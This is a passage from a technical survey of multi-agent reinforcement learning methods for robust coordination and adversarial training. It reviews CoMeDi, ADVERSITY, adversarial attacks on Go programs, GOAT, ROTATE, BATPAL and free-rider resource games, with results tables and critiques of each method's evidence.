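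Scores with other bots are better evidence that the new conventions are real. The ADVERSITY policy trained to differ from Rank Bot uses colour hints to point out playable cards. It scored about 20 with each of Color Bot and the off-belief bot, neither of which it had trained with, so its low score with Rank Bot reflects incompatible conventions. The plain policy trained for the same purpose scored about 1 or less with each.

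The evidence for a legitimate convention is weaker for the policy trained to differ from the off-belief bot. It scored at most about 4 with every other policy in the comparison. It might follow a legitimate convention that no other policy uses, but these scores can't confirm that. A low sabotage count isn't proof either, because the count misses policies that play cards they know nothing about. Cui and colleagues found that the plain policy for Color Bot did this.

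ADVERSITY takes a lot of compute and requires a turn-based game with visible actions and hidden information. Cui and colleagues designed it to produce partners for testing other agents, and they did not train an agent with those partners to see whether it became more robust.

### Mixed-play

In Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so there are no hidden cards to deal again. Sarkar and colleagues therefore fixed adversarial diversity differently, with an algorithm called CoMeDi. It adds a type of training game called mixed-play. Until a random moment in the game, each player's moves come at random from either the new policy or an existing one. From then on, the new policy controls both players and earns the normal reward.

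A cook that sees its handshake fail can no longer conclude that a low score is good, since the game may be about to continue as self-play. The full objective is

$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\alpha J(\pi_n,\pi^*)+\beta J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the existing policy that works best with the new one, $J_M$ is the return from the second part of mixed-play, and $\beta$ is its weight.

Sarkar and colleagues tested the effect of $\beta$ in a game on a beam with five positions. In each of two rounds, both players simultaneously move one or two positions and score a point if they land together. They lose a little for landing apart and a lot for stepping off the beam, and a perfect game scores 2. Self-play produced a first convention that suited a scripted partner that breaks ties to the right. A useful second convention would suit a partner that breaks ties to the left.

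| Mixed-play weight $\beta$ | Self-play | Cross-play with the first convention | Score with the left-leaning partner | Cross-play games in which a player steps off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 1.128 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 1.272 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 1.384 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 1.232 | 0% |

Without mixed-play, the policy sabotages some cross-play games by stepping off the beam, and it also plays worse with itself. A mixed-play weight of 0.5 fixes both problems. With a weight of 1, the policy repeats the first convention exactly in 24% of games, so too much mixed-play also reduces diversity. The right weight presumably differs between games, and a designer needs some way to detect sabotage in order to choose it.

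The method also assumes that players lose some reward by performing a handshake. If they can send messages without losing reward, a pair can repeat the handshake at every step, so a policy that takes over after mixed moves can immediately detect that it is playing with itself. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) avoids it by drawing partners from a frozen generative model, which cannot learn a new handshake.

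### Cooking with people

Sarkar and colleagues generated eight conventions and trained one agent on all of them. The agent maximises its self-play score while imitating how each convention plays with itself. They then asked 25 people to play a cooking game with this agent and three others. Below, the "plain" agent learned from conventions generated without mixed-play, and the "action diversity" agent learned from conventions trained to differ in their actions. The scores are the average number of dishes served per 40-second game.

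| Kitchen | CoMeDi | Plain adversarial diversity | Action diversity | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 3.68 | 2.48 | 2.24 | 2.08 |
| Cramped Room | 4.72 | 4.28 | 3.36 | 3.68 |

Coordination Ring is a kitchen with a circular path, where the cooks get in each other's way unless they agree on how to move. CoMeDi beat every other agent in both kitchens by a statistically significant margin. It also beat an expert human player's average of 3.25 in Coordination Ring, though that average comes from only eight other participants.

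The improvement may not come mainly from knowing more conventions. Sarkar and colleagues trained a classifier to match situations from the Coordination Ring games to the eight conventions. Just under half clearly matched one convention, and half of those matched the one that ordinary self-play had found. That convention was also the most frequent match for 20 of the 25 people. If most people were using the self-play convention, a clash of conventions can't easily explain why the self-play agent did worst with them.

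Another possible explanation is that a population exposes the agent to more situations. *OvercookedV2* (2025) supports this by attributing most failures with new partners in the original Overcooked to states the agents had rarely or never seen in training. It argues that the game is therefore a poor test of coordination. In its revised version, where cooks have different information and some events are random, covering every state in training was no longer enough to coordinate well.

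CoMeDi's agent has no memory, so it can't recall which convention it and its partner were just using. One user complained that it sometimes broke the flow they had established. In Cramped Room, some agents picked up an onion and waited for the human to fetch a plate. If the human didn't, the agents stood still, because no convention in the population had led to that situation.

### Was the diversity real?

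Lauffer and colleagues challenged these methods in 2025. They trained pairs of policies in the cramped kitchen with CoMeDi, plain adversarial diversity, and their own version of adversarial diversity, which uses manipulators to keep each policy rational.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Plain adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial diversity with manipulators | 240 | 240 |

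In cross-play games in the cramped kitchen, policies from the two older methods stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partners couldn't finish a dish. These methods scored almost perfectly on the usual measure of diversity, while the new method scored zero. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that the kitchen offers very little real diversity and that cross-play scores there are so low only because of sabotage.

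This doesn't contradict the paper's own attack on the self-play cook, which relied on one direction even though the kitchen doesn't require it. A cook that can handle either direction loses nothing in self-play, and the version with manipulators accepts a low cross-play score only where doing so helps self-play. That version is therefore good at producing flexible cooks but less useful for collecting every habit a rigid partner might have.

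The same contrast appeared in the coin game with an added penalty of 0.1 for both agents whenever either stood in the top-left corner. CoMeDi's policies learned to go there in cross-play and received large negative scores. Policies trained with manipulators avoided the corner in both self-play and cross-play.

A game in which each player makes one decision shows how sabotage can persist even when handshakes are impossible. One player picks a row of a table, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell as their reward.

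| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the existing convention is B with E. The natural alternative is A with C, which scores 1 in self-play and 0 in both mixed pairings. If the second player switches from C to D, the self-play score falls to 0.9, but one of the mixed pairings now scores −1, so the average cross-play score is −0.5. With the cross-play weight of 0.5 that Sarkar and colleagues used in Overcooked, the two options are worth

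$$1-0.5\times 0=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9-0.5\times(-0.5)=1.15 .$$

D therefore scores higher on the objective, although C earns more reward whatever the other player does. Hiding the partner's identity doesn't change this, because the players choose before they observe anything. Mixed-play can't help either, because the game has no later moves. The rationality constraint excludes D because D is never a best response.

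Lauffer and colleagues use games of this kind to argue that ADVERSITY has the same flaw as CoMeDi, but they ran experiments on CoMeDi and not on ADVERSITY. The low sabotage counts in Hanabi suggest that the flaw matters less there. CoMeDi's behaviour depended heavily on the mixed-play weight in the beam experiment, so a different weight might have given a less extreme result in the cramped kitchen.

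The results with people also hold despite the challenge. The agent that people cooked with had imitated each convention only in self-play, where the policies don't sabotage each other, so it had no blocking to copy. Even the agent that learned from conventions generated without mixed-play served more dishes with people than the self-play agent did. A population can therefore be useful for training even when its measured diversity is partly false.

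### Thirty policies in a grid

To see which methods produce adaptable agents, Lauffer and colleagues paired 30 policies with one another in several games. Ten came from self-play, five with a small bonus for random behaviour and five with a larger one. Another ten came from plain adversarial diversity and ten from the version with manipulators. Each of these two methods was run five times, with two policies trained per run. Each cell of the cross-play grid shows the average reward of one pairing over 1,000 games.

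In the cramped kitchen and in Forced Coordination, where one cook has to pass ingredients to the other across a counter, self-play policies often worked well with others from the same group but often scored close to zero with policies from other groups. In Forced Coordination, the two self-play groups were completely incompatible, although they differed only in the size of the bonus.

In Forced Coordination, policies trained with manipulators did nearly perfectly with any partner when they played the cook who receives the onions. They could adapt to any way of passing onions, while the other policies in that role could handle only one. The policies trained with manipulators did less well as the cook who passes the onions. In two larger kitchens with several possible strategies, self-play policies from different seeds scored very low together, and policies trained with manipulators did much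 better. In simplified Hanabi, their advantage over self-play with the larger bonus was small or absent.

These policies learn at the same time in populations of two, rather than training with a large set of frozen partners. Each policy looks for conventions that the other can't handle and spends a small share of its training with the other. Lauffer and colleagues found that shares of 5% to 10% were better for finding different conventions, and 10% to 20% were better for producing robust agents. The benefit therefore seems to come partly from practice with a partner that keeps changing.

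Some low scores in the grids may come from partners that block the plate dispenser. The poor coordination between the two self-play groups is better evidence because neither group had an incentive to sabotage the other.

### Average partners, worst partners and adversaries

A high average over unfamiliar partners is not the same as robustness to an adversary. For a tested agent $\nu$ and a set $T$ of test partners,

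$$\min_{\pi_\alpha}J(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha)\ \le\ \min_{\pi\in T}J(\pi_\nu,\pi)\ \le\ \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{\pi\in T}J(\pi_\nu,\pi).$$

The right-hand side is the average score over the test set. Sarkar and colleagues report this average for human partners, and a row of a cross-play grid estimates it for trained policies. The middle term is the score with the worst partner in the set. The left-hand side is the minimum score that an adversary searches for.

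Teiletche and colleagues report the middle term. They tested their agents and four older kinds of agent in four games. In one, two agents have to meet at one of four landmarks. In the others, they collect food that neither can lift alone, hunt rabbits or stags, or cook. The table shows each kind of agent's score with the worst scripted partner, averaged over five runs.

| Training population | Landmarks | Food | Hunting | Overcooked |
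|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.0 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.00 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.0 |
| Maximum Entropy | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 2.3 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 11.2 |
| PopGen | 1.41 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 31.2 |

CoMeDi's search for incompatible partners helps when the agents have to agree on a landmark, which is almost a pure choice between conventions, but it is the weakest method in the food and hunting games. PopGen has the highest score in every game, but in Overcooked the standard deviation across its five runs is 44.6, which is larger than the score. The test may also favour PopGen, because both its training partners and the test partners are scripted programs with distinct roles.

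A population can also miss a strategy that matters to people. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a CoMeDi population in Overcooked that never learned to use tomatoes. Agents trained on this population did poorly with human players. A generative model built from the population's games had the same gap, although it still improved the agents somewhat.

No fixed list of training partners can rule out an adversary that exploits the skill the agent learned from them. The agent that learned to copy its partner's last move in the five-round corridor scores at least 4 with every partner in its population. An adversary can hold it to 0 by keeping right in the first round and switching sides in every later round, because the agent then always copies the move the adversary has just abandoned.

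A partner that switches sides in the same rhythm would score 5 with this adversary, so the adversary isn't sabotaging the game. Training with the population replaced the convention "keep left" with the expectation that partners stay on one side. The copying agent does worse with this adversary than an agent that always keeps left, which would score 2 because the adversary keeps left in two of the five rounds.

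### New adversaries against population-trained agents

Czempin and Gleave tested population-based training by training a main agent against $n$ opponents and then attacking the frozen agent with new adversaries. The opponents differed only in their random seeds. Training alternated between the opponents and the main agent, and each of them trained for 25 million steps.

In the zero-sum version of laser tag, victims trained against populations of 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents. The larger the population, the longer an adversary generally had to train before it outscored its victim. With 80 opponents, this took almost twice the self-play average of under 15 million steps, although each increase in population size helped less than the one before.

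The protection is expensive, because the total training is $n+1$ times that of the main agent. For 80 opponents this comes to

$$81\times 25\text{ million}\approx 2\text{ billion steps},$$

about 80 times as much as for self-play. The defender spends roughly 2 billion extra steps to make the attacker spend fewer than 15 million more. Czempin and Gleave argue that this can still be worthwhile if the defender has far more computing power or can limit how often outsiders may play against the agent.

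Population training also delayed the attack but did not stop it. Adversaries trained for up to 50 million steps eventually outscored the population-trained victims on average. Against self-play victims, the adversaries' average performance fell after about 20 million steps, so these victims did better than the population-trained ones against attackers that trained for longer. Czempin and Gleave suspect that adversary training is less stable against self-play victims. If so, the decline shows a weakness of the attack, which a better attacker could avoid by stopping at its best point.

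In Simple Push, the game with two landmarks and a channel for meaningless messages, a much smaller population was enough. When the aggressor had trained against two opponents, new adversaries trained for 25 million steps earned only about the same return as an ordinary defender. Populations of 4, 8 and 16 gave no clear further benefit. Adversaries trained for twice as long slightly outperformed the victims.

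Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, and that Simple Push allows only a handful. They also suggest, less encouragingly for the defence, that because the attack depended on the message channel, a second opponent that sends different messages may be enough to teach the aggressor to ignore messages.

Both games are zero-sum, so the opponents in the population search for the main agent's weaknesses throughout training, which cooperative partners would not do. The new adversaries also used the same learning algorithm as the population, so Czempin and Gleave expect them to resemble its members. The results therefore can't show how an agent trained with a population of cooperative partners would fare against an adversary, or how well the defence would work against a different kind of attack.

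The closest test in a cooperative game is Lauffer and colleagues' regret attack in the coin game. The victim trained with adversarial diversity with manipulators scored 0.25, and the victim trained with self-play scored 0.16. So although the diversity method did well in the cross-play grids, it gave little protection against an adversary.

That comparison involves a population of only two. Its victims could neither see their partner nor remember earlier observations, so they had little chance to use the adaptability that a population is supposed to teach. A fairer test would freeze agents with memory from Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and PopGen and attack each with several constrained adversaries in a game where partners can see each other. The baseline would be a self-play agent attacked with the same budget.

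## Does training against an adversary make conventions robust?

Training with a population of partners prepares an agent for whatever conventions those partners happen to have, whereas adversarial training searches for behaviour that exploits the agent. The designer trains an adversary against the agent, trains the agent to cope with it, and can then repeat both steps. A good score against the training adversary is weak evidence that the defence works, because the agent may have learned to handle only that one policy. A stricter test is to freeze the defended agent and train a new adversary against it.

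Gleave and colleagues ran this test on the runner in You Shall Not Pass, which had lost 87% of its games against an adversarial blocker that lay on the ground. They trained one copy of the runner further against only the adversary, and another against either the adversary or the ordinary blocker, chosen at random for each game. The adversary then won about 10% of games against either copy. The first copy had lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker, while the second lost to it in 57% of games, up from 48% before the extra training.

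Gleave's team then trained a new adversary against each copy. The new adversaries won at least as often as the original one had, and they also beat the undefended runner. The original adversary had made the runner fall without touching it, but the new ones lay flat and tripped it up. Gleave and colleagues conclude that the defence protects against confusion and so forces the attacker to rely on physical obstruction. That would be progress, though the evidence comes from one runner in one game. The masking test could check this conclusion, since a runner that can't see its opponent should trip over it at least as often as one that can.

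### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

One round of extra training is a modest defence. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested more thorough defences in Go, a game that should favour the defender. Go programs already play far better than people, an adversary can only make legal moves, and in a zero-sum game robust play need not be weaker against ordinary opponents. The known attack is also easy to describe, and amateurs quickly learn to avoid it. The adversary gets the program to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which the program wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures the whole group.

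The first defence, which KataGo's developer had already introduced, was to start a small share of the program's self-play games from positions that contained the trap, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. For the second, Tseng's team alternated between training the program and training the adversary for nine rounds. In each round, the program played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself until its win rate levelled off, and then the adversary trained against the improved program. For the third, the team trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network instead combines information from small neighbourhoods, so it might misjudge a large ring.

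The first two defences stopped the attacks they had trained on. The original adversary never beat the first program, and each program in the nine-round sequence quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it had just faced. The table shows the results when Tseng and colleagues trained adversaries against the finished programs. The third column gives the amount of search before each move. KataGo is superhuman at about 64 and above, and the original attack won 97% of games against an undefended KataGo at 4,096.

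| Defence | New attack | Search by the program | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap positions (December 2023 network) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Trap positions (December 2023 network) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trap positions (May 2024 network) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by the last adversary in the sequence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by an adversary from outside the sequence | 512 | 81% |
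| Nine rounds | The same outside adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exploits a new weakness. The program needlessly sacrifices two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. The attack took 6% of the computation used to train the program, and the outside adversary needed less than 5%.

The nine rounds of training made attacks harder. Deeper search by the program almost stopped the outside adversary from winning, but it had not done the same to the original attack on the undefended program. However, the last adversary in the sequence, which trained for longer than its predecessors, still won 42% of games at the deepest search setting. Its training took 26% as much computation as the program's.

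Nearly all the successful attacks were still versions of the ring, differing in its size, its position and the stones inside it. These differences matter little to a human defender, but the program had to learn each version separately. Producing new versions took most of the computation, with the attack side using 18 times as much as the defence side over the nine rounds. An agent could likewise learn to defend a convention against only one version of an attack at a time. For example, a cook that trains against a partner who circles counterclockwise might learn to handle that partner without learning to check which way a partner is going.

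### Choosing among ready-made partners

In a common-payoff game, the designer also has to restrict the adversary so that it doesn't simply sabotage the task, for example by blocking the kitchen. Lauffer and colleagues did this with manipulators, and their best coin-game victim kept most of its reward under a newly trained regret attack. This remains the clearest success in a cooperative game.

Paresh Chaudhary and colleagues propose another restriction in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*. Their method, GOAT, lets the adversary choose a partner but not train one. The partners come from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each recorded game into a list of 16 numbers and learns to reproduce a player's actions from that list. They recorded 100,000 Overcooked games between members of a Maximum Entropy population, trained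 the autoencoder on them, and froze it. Any list of 16 numbers then produces a partner, including partners that blend the habits of several recorded players.

A second small network, the adversary, searches for lists that produce difficult cooks. It receives random numbers $z$ and turns them into a new list $f(z)$, which the frozen generator turns into a partner $\pi_{f(z)}$. That partner plays one game with a copy of itself and another with the agent $\pi_\nu$. The objective is

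$$\min_{\pi_\nu}\max_f\;\mathbb{E}_z\Big[J(\pi_{f(z)},\pi_{f(z)})-J(\pi_{f(z)},\pi_\nu)\Big].$$

The adversary learns to widen the gap between the two scores, and the agent learns to close it. The partner's own weights never change, so it can't learn new ways to sabotage the game.

The gap approximates cooperative regret but takes less computation, because it uses the partner's score with its own copy instead of its score with its best response. The two measures can disagree about specialists. A cook that only loads the pots scores 0 with its copy, because nobody serves the soup, so its measured regret can't be above 0 even if the agent also scores 0 with it. Its true regret could still be high, since a different cook might serve the soup and score well with it. The adversary is therefore unlikely to pick specialists, although the agent needs to learn to work with them too.

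Chaudhary and colleagues argue that a generator trained on cooperative games can't simulate sabotage, but their experiment shows that this isn't enough, because the frozen generator could still produce a useless partner, a cook that stood still in a corner. When they trained the adversary to minimise the agent's return instead of maximising regret, it mostly stayed in one region of the generator's space that included this cook. The resulting agent did worse with a model of human play than the one trained on regret. The regret objective rejects the motionless cook because two motionless cooks also score 0.

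Chaudhary's team tested GOAT in two of the more complicated kitchens. With a partner that imitated recorded human players, it scored higher and learned faster than four methods based on simulated populations. The team then had 40 people each play one round with each of six agents. The most informative comparison is with GAMMA, which uses the same kind of generator but draws partners from it at random. In Counter Circuit, the two did not differ significantly, which the team attributes to both being near the best possible score. In Multi-Strategy Counter, where players can make soup from onions or tomatoes, people scored 38% more with GOAT than with GAMMA. The adversary's search seems to help most when partners have more ways to differ.

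The significance tests for this study are less convincing. The paper reports a p-value of about $10^{-180}$ for the comparison with CoMeDi in Multi-Strategy Counter. A t-test on at most 40 games per agent could hardly produce a value that small, so the test may have treated many related measurements from the same game as independent.

### What a frozen generator leaves out

GOAT's adversary can find the hardest partner that the generator can produce, but it can't find a convention that the generator never learned. Suppose a game has ten equally likely conventions and the designer builds the generator from eight self-play agents with different seeds. The chance that none of them uses a particular convention is

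$$\Big(1-\tfrac1{10}\Big)^8\approx 0.43 ,$$

so on average more than four of the ten conventions are missing. A generator might interpolate between left and right in a corridor, but it has no obvious way of inventing a recipe or a signal that nobody in the recordings used. The tomato example has already shown such a gap passing from a population to a generator. GOAT narrows the search further by penalising the adversary for straying far from the typical range of the generator's inputs.

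In a simple matrix game where several cells earned a reward, GOAT covered all of them and gave more weight to the better ones. Policies trained by self-play or with a Maximum Entropy population got stuck on some of the cells. But Chaudhary and colleagues had built GOAT's generator from eight CoMeDi policies, and CoMeDi had already found every rewarding cell. The test therefore shows that GOAT can choose sensibly among known conventions, but it doesn't settle whether training against an adversary makes conventions robust.

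They also plotted the adversary's choices during training. The adversary concentrated on one region of the generator's space, then moved to another, presumably once the agent had adapted. The agent may have been repairing one weakness after another. But GOAT doesn't store old partners for later practice, so the agent could equally have been forgetting them as it learned new ones. Freezing the agent and restarting the adversary would show which explanation is right, but the paper reports only tests with people and with a model of human play.

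### ROTATE's growing collection of partners

ROTATE, the method of Wang and colleagues, keeps old partners as it trains new ones. In the first phase of each iteration, the agent stays fixed while a new partner and its best response train from scratch. The partner maximises the agent's regret, subject to the competence terms that discourage sabotage. In the second phase, the new partner stays fixed and joins a collection of all earlier partners, and the agent trains with partners drawn from the collection with equal probability.

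The five-round corridor shows why the collection matters. Suppose the agent has memory but starts out always keeping left. The first partner always keeps right, so the agent scores 0, although an agent that also kept right would score 5. After training with that partner, the agent always keeps right, so the next partner keeps left. With both partners in the collection, the agent learns to pick a side in the first round and then copy its partner's last move. The third partner switches sides every round, so copying its last move puts the agent on the wrong side.

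An agent that trains with all three partners can score at least 4 with each. It opens on the right, stays there for the second round if the partner also kept right, and can identify its partner by the end of that round. An agent that trained only with the newest partner would also learn to switch sides every round, and would score 3 with the partner that keeps right and 2 with the one that keeps left. Wang and colleagues found the same effect when they removed the collection, which lowered performance with unfamiliar partners on five of the six tasks.

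They draw partners with equal probability because always choosing the one the agent handles worst can stall learning. In a one-round corridor, for example, the agent would switch back and forth between adapting to a partner that keeps left and adapting to one that keeps right, and learn nothing else. If the agent still handles an old convention badly, the generator can produce it again, so equal sampling doesn't remove the pressure to improve.

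The September 2026 version of the paper compares ROTATE with six other methods on five Overcooked kitchens and a foraging game. Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and BRDiv (another method based on adversarial diversity) build a set of partners before training the agent. COLE expands its set during training. PAIRED trains the agent together with a regret-maximising partner and that partner's best response. The sixth method uses partners that minimise the agent's return. Every method trained for the same number of environment steps.

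For each task, Wang's team prepared between 9 and 13 test partners that could all score well with a suitable teammate. Some came from ordinary training with different seeds and bonus rewards, some came from BRDiv, and some were hand-written programs. ROTATE had the highest average return on five of the six tasks, and kept that lead when the researchers compared worst results instead of averages. CoMeDi was the strongest competing method. It nearly matched ROTATE in two kitchens, mainly because it did very well with the test partners from ordinary training, while ROTATE's results were more even.

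How strongly training should require partners to be competent depends on the task. Higher competence weights always raised the agent's scores with its own training partners, which had become easier to work with. With unfamiliar partners, higher weights also helped in the foraging game, but intermediate weights worked best in the Counter Circuit kitchen. Choosing the weight by training scores alone would therefore make the partners too cooperative in Counter Circuit.

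ROTATE's competence terms also discourage training partners that make the task impossible, so the agent gets little practice at working around real saboteurs. This probably explains why ROTATE came second to training with return-minimising partners in Asymmetric Advantages, where one cook can do the task alone.

The main results that Wang and colleagues report for ROTATE come from test partners that were not trained against any of the agents. These results are good evidence about unfamiliar teammates, but they don't show how easily an adversary could find the agent's next weakness. A stricter test would run ROTATE's partner generator once more against the finished agent, without training the agent further, and measure the agent's regret with the new adversary.

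### Making partners out of the agent itself

*Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler way to produce partners than GOAT or ROTATE, with no population and no trained adversary. It creates each partner by mixing the agent's current policy with random behaviour that favours some actions over others. The mixture controls how skilled the partner is, and the bias towards certain actions gives it habits. The method then selects the partners whose games with the agent vary most in return.

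Variance is a simple measure of whether there is something to learn. If a pair scores $R$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the variance of the return is

$$R^2p(1-p),$$

which is largest at $p=\tfrac12$. A hopeless partner always scores 0 and an easy one always scores $R$, so both have zero variance and neither is selected. This removes saboteurs without any need to estimate a best response.

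Selecting partners for high score variance can also remove the clearest clashes of convention. In the one-round corridor, an agent that always keeps left scores 0 every time with a partner that always keeps right, so the variance is zero, just as it would be if the partner blocked the way. This method would favor a partner that keeps right half the time. Such a partner may still help a more complex agent begin adapting, but the selection rule can't distinguish a partner that nobody could work with from one that only this agent can't work with, a distinction regret was designed to make.

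Ruhdorfer and colleagues report strong results in foraging, Overcooked and a version of Overcooked with varied kitchens, compared with methods that train a population of partners and methods that don't. Their distinct finding is that such a simple method can compete with the population-based ones. The evidence again comes from test partners and a study with people, which can't show how the agent would do against an adversary trained to exploit it.

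### When the type of adversary is unknown

In a larger team, the agents may not know which member is hostile, or whether any is. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, also want to protect teams from members that are faulty or have some other goal. Training only against the worst adversary can leave a team poorly prepared for these milder cases.

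Their method, BATPAL, sorts adversaries by the damage they do to an ordinary team. Let $V_{\max}$ be that team's normal return, $V_{\min}$ its return with the worst possible adversary in a given member's place, and $V$ its return with the adversary in question. The severity of that adversary is

$$\eta=\frac{V_{\max}-V}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}} .$$

If the normal return is 100 and the lowest is 20, an adversary that reduces the return to 70 has a severity of 30/80, or 0.375. Kazari and Dán divide the scale into four equal ranges, so this adversary falls in the second.

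For each range, an adversary trains to do as much harm as possible to the defended team as that team learns, while keeping its severity against the original team within the range. This takes two sets of games, one with each team. Without the constraint, all four adversaries could end up using the same attack. The defended team trains both against these adversaries and in games without one. A network with memory uses what an agent has seen to estimate which teammate, if any, is hostile and how severe the attack is. The agent's policy takes that estimate into account.

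The table shows some of the win rates in a StarCraft battle with five agents. "Best rival" is the highest win rate among three earlier defences. The last column gives the win rate of a team that trained against that particular attack and knew it was coming.

| Attack | BATPAL | Best rival | No defence | Team prepared for this attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| Minimises team reward | 72% | 35% | 0% | 75% |
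| Also tries to look normal | 52% | 27% | 10% | 83% |
| Tries harder to look normal | 71% | 74% | 38% | 90% |
| Trained against an earlier defence | 38% | 20% | 0% | 65% |

BATPAL lost almost no performance when all the agents cooperated, and it usually did best under attack. Without its estimate of the situation, its win rate against the reward-minimising attack fell from 72% to 33%. Surprisingly, telling the agents the true severity gave only 34%. Kazari and Dán point out that severity doesn't identify the attack. An agent that always received the correct label in training may also rely on it too heavily when a new attack carries the same label.

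The middle three attacks in the table were new to every team. Kazari and Dán trained them by holding the other agents' policies fixed, but the paper's main text doesn't specify whether those policies were the defended team's. The results suggest that these attacks were not the worst case for BATPAL. In all four environments, the attack trained against an earlier defence hurt BATPAL more than the new attack meant to minimise team reward. A successful search aimed at BATPAL should have done at least as much damage.

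There is a mathematical guarantee, but it covers a more ideal case. If a team plays the best worst-case policy for severity range $k$ out of $K$, its regret against any adversary in that range is at most

$$\frac{k}{K}(V_{\max}-V_{\min}).$$

With the values above and four ranges, the limit is 20 for the mildest adversaries and 80 for the most severe. The proof assumes that agents see the full state and have the exact best worst-case policy for the range, but neither is true of the trained team.

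Severity also groups adversaries by how much harm they do, regardless of the cause. For a corridor team that always keeps left, a partner that keeps right and one that blocks the way are equally severe. Once the team learns to handle the partner that keeps right, the blocker does more harm, so training that selects the worst adversary in the range will select the blocker. BATPAL may therefore make a team more robust overall without making its conventions more flexible.

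### Free-riders that learn to wait

*Learning to Contest*, by the independent researcher Can Savcı, compares several ways of training against an adversary and then attacks the trained agents again. Six agents play for 100 steps, and at each step every agent either claims one unit of a resource or yields. A single claimer gets the whole unit. If several agents claim it, they lose a fraction $c$ of it and split the rest. If nobody claims it, it goes to whichever agent has the least.

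A team in which everyone yields is fair and efficient, but a free-rider that always claims takes everything. A teammate can limit this by claiming too. Each then gets $(1-c)/2$ from that unit, whereas otherwise the free-rider would get 1 and the teammate nothing. Claiming when nobody is free-riding wastes the resource, so teammates have to work out from the others' behaviour whether to contest.

Savcı measures exploitation by comparing what the free-riders get with their fair share. With $N$ agents, a set $\mathcal D$ of $n$ free-riders, and $u_i$ for the amount that agent $i$ collects,

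$$\rho=\frac{N\sum_{i\in\mathcal D}u_i}{n\sum_i u_i}.$$

A value of 1 is fair. For a single free-rider in a team of six, $\rho=1.5$ means it took a quarter of everything the agents received, and $\rho=6$ means it took all.

The simplest adversarial scheme trains the team alongside one free-rider that also learns. Another uses four learning free-riders and picks one for each episode. The third builds a league by repeatedly adding a new free-rider trained to exploit the current team, then training the team against the whole collection, much as ROTATE does with partners. Savcı froze each finished team and trained a new free-rider against it. The results were about 1.2 to 1.5 for all three schemes, compared with 1.8 to 2.2 for teams trained against a fixed free-rider that always claims.

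A lone free-rider took between a fifth and a quarter of the resource from teams trained against a learning adversary, and about a third from teams trained against a fixed one. It would have taken everything from an unprotected team. Training against a fixed adversary therefore gave most of the protection, and a learning adversary added a smaller but useful amount. Whether teams trained against one opponent, four or a league made no clear difference, but Savcı compared these only at $c=0.3$ and $c=0.5$, with five seeds each. The league may still be a safer choice, because the paper describes training with a single free-rider as unreliable when little is wasted.

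The new free-rider was an incomplete test. Savcı also tried pitting teams trained with the league against a simple script that always claims.

| Waste $c$ | $\rho$ with a newly trained free-rider | $\rho$ with the script |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 0.7 | 1.51 | 2.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 3.93 |

At $c=0.9$, the scripted free-rider took about 65% of what the agents received and the trained one only 20%. The trained free-rider had learned to claim almost nothing for the first three quarters of the episode and then claim often near the end, when its teammates had little time left to respond. Savcı calls this deterrence. The team's response discourages a free-rider that learns from it but doesn't stop one that keeps claiming regardless.

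Part of the gap may come from what $\rho$ measures. Suppose one teammate contests every claim at $c=0.9$. Over 100 steps, the free-rider and that teammate each get $100\times0.05=5$ units, and the others get nothing. Then

$$\rho=\frac{6\times5}{5+5}=3,$$

which looks like severe exploitation, although the free-rider would have received about 17 units from fair sharing. A free-rider that maximises its own amount has good reason to avoid this outcome. The script can cause it because it has no interest in its own return, which makes it closer to a saboteur than to an ordinary free-rider.

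The team's training objective mattered as well as its opponents. The same league training didn't fix three older methods that reward a team for fairness. One of them often learned to have everyone claim all the time, which limited free-riding but wasted the resource. Under the stricter test that included the script, neither these methods nor Savcı's own kept $\rho$ below 1.6 with little waste once $c$ reached 0.5.

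When a contested unit is lost completely ($c=1$), every learned policy did worse than hand-written rules that tracked how often each agent claimed and punished any agent that claimed too much. The rules held learning free-riders to exactly 1.0, while league-trained teams left them at about 1.8. Savcı attributes the difference to credibility, since the rules always punish and the learned teams punish only with some probability. The rules' advantage depends on knowing in advance what a free-rider looks like, and on a setting where punishing loses nothing. When less of a contested unit is lost, permanent punishment destroys resources that a more measured response would have saved.

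## Can any agent be robust to every partner, and what does robustness cost?

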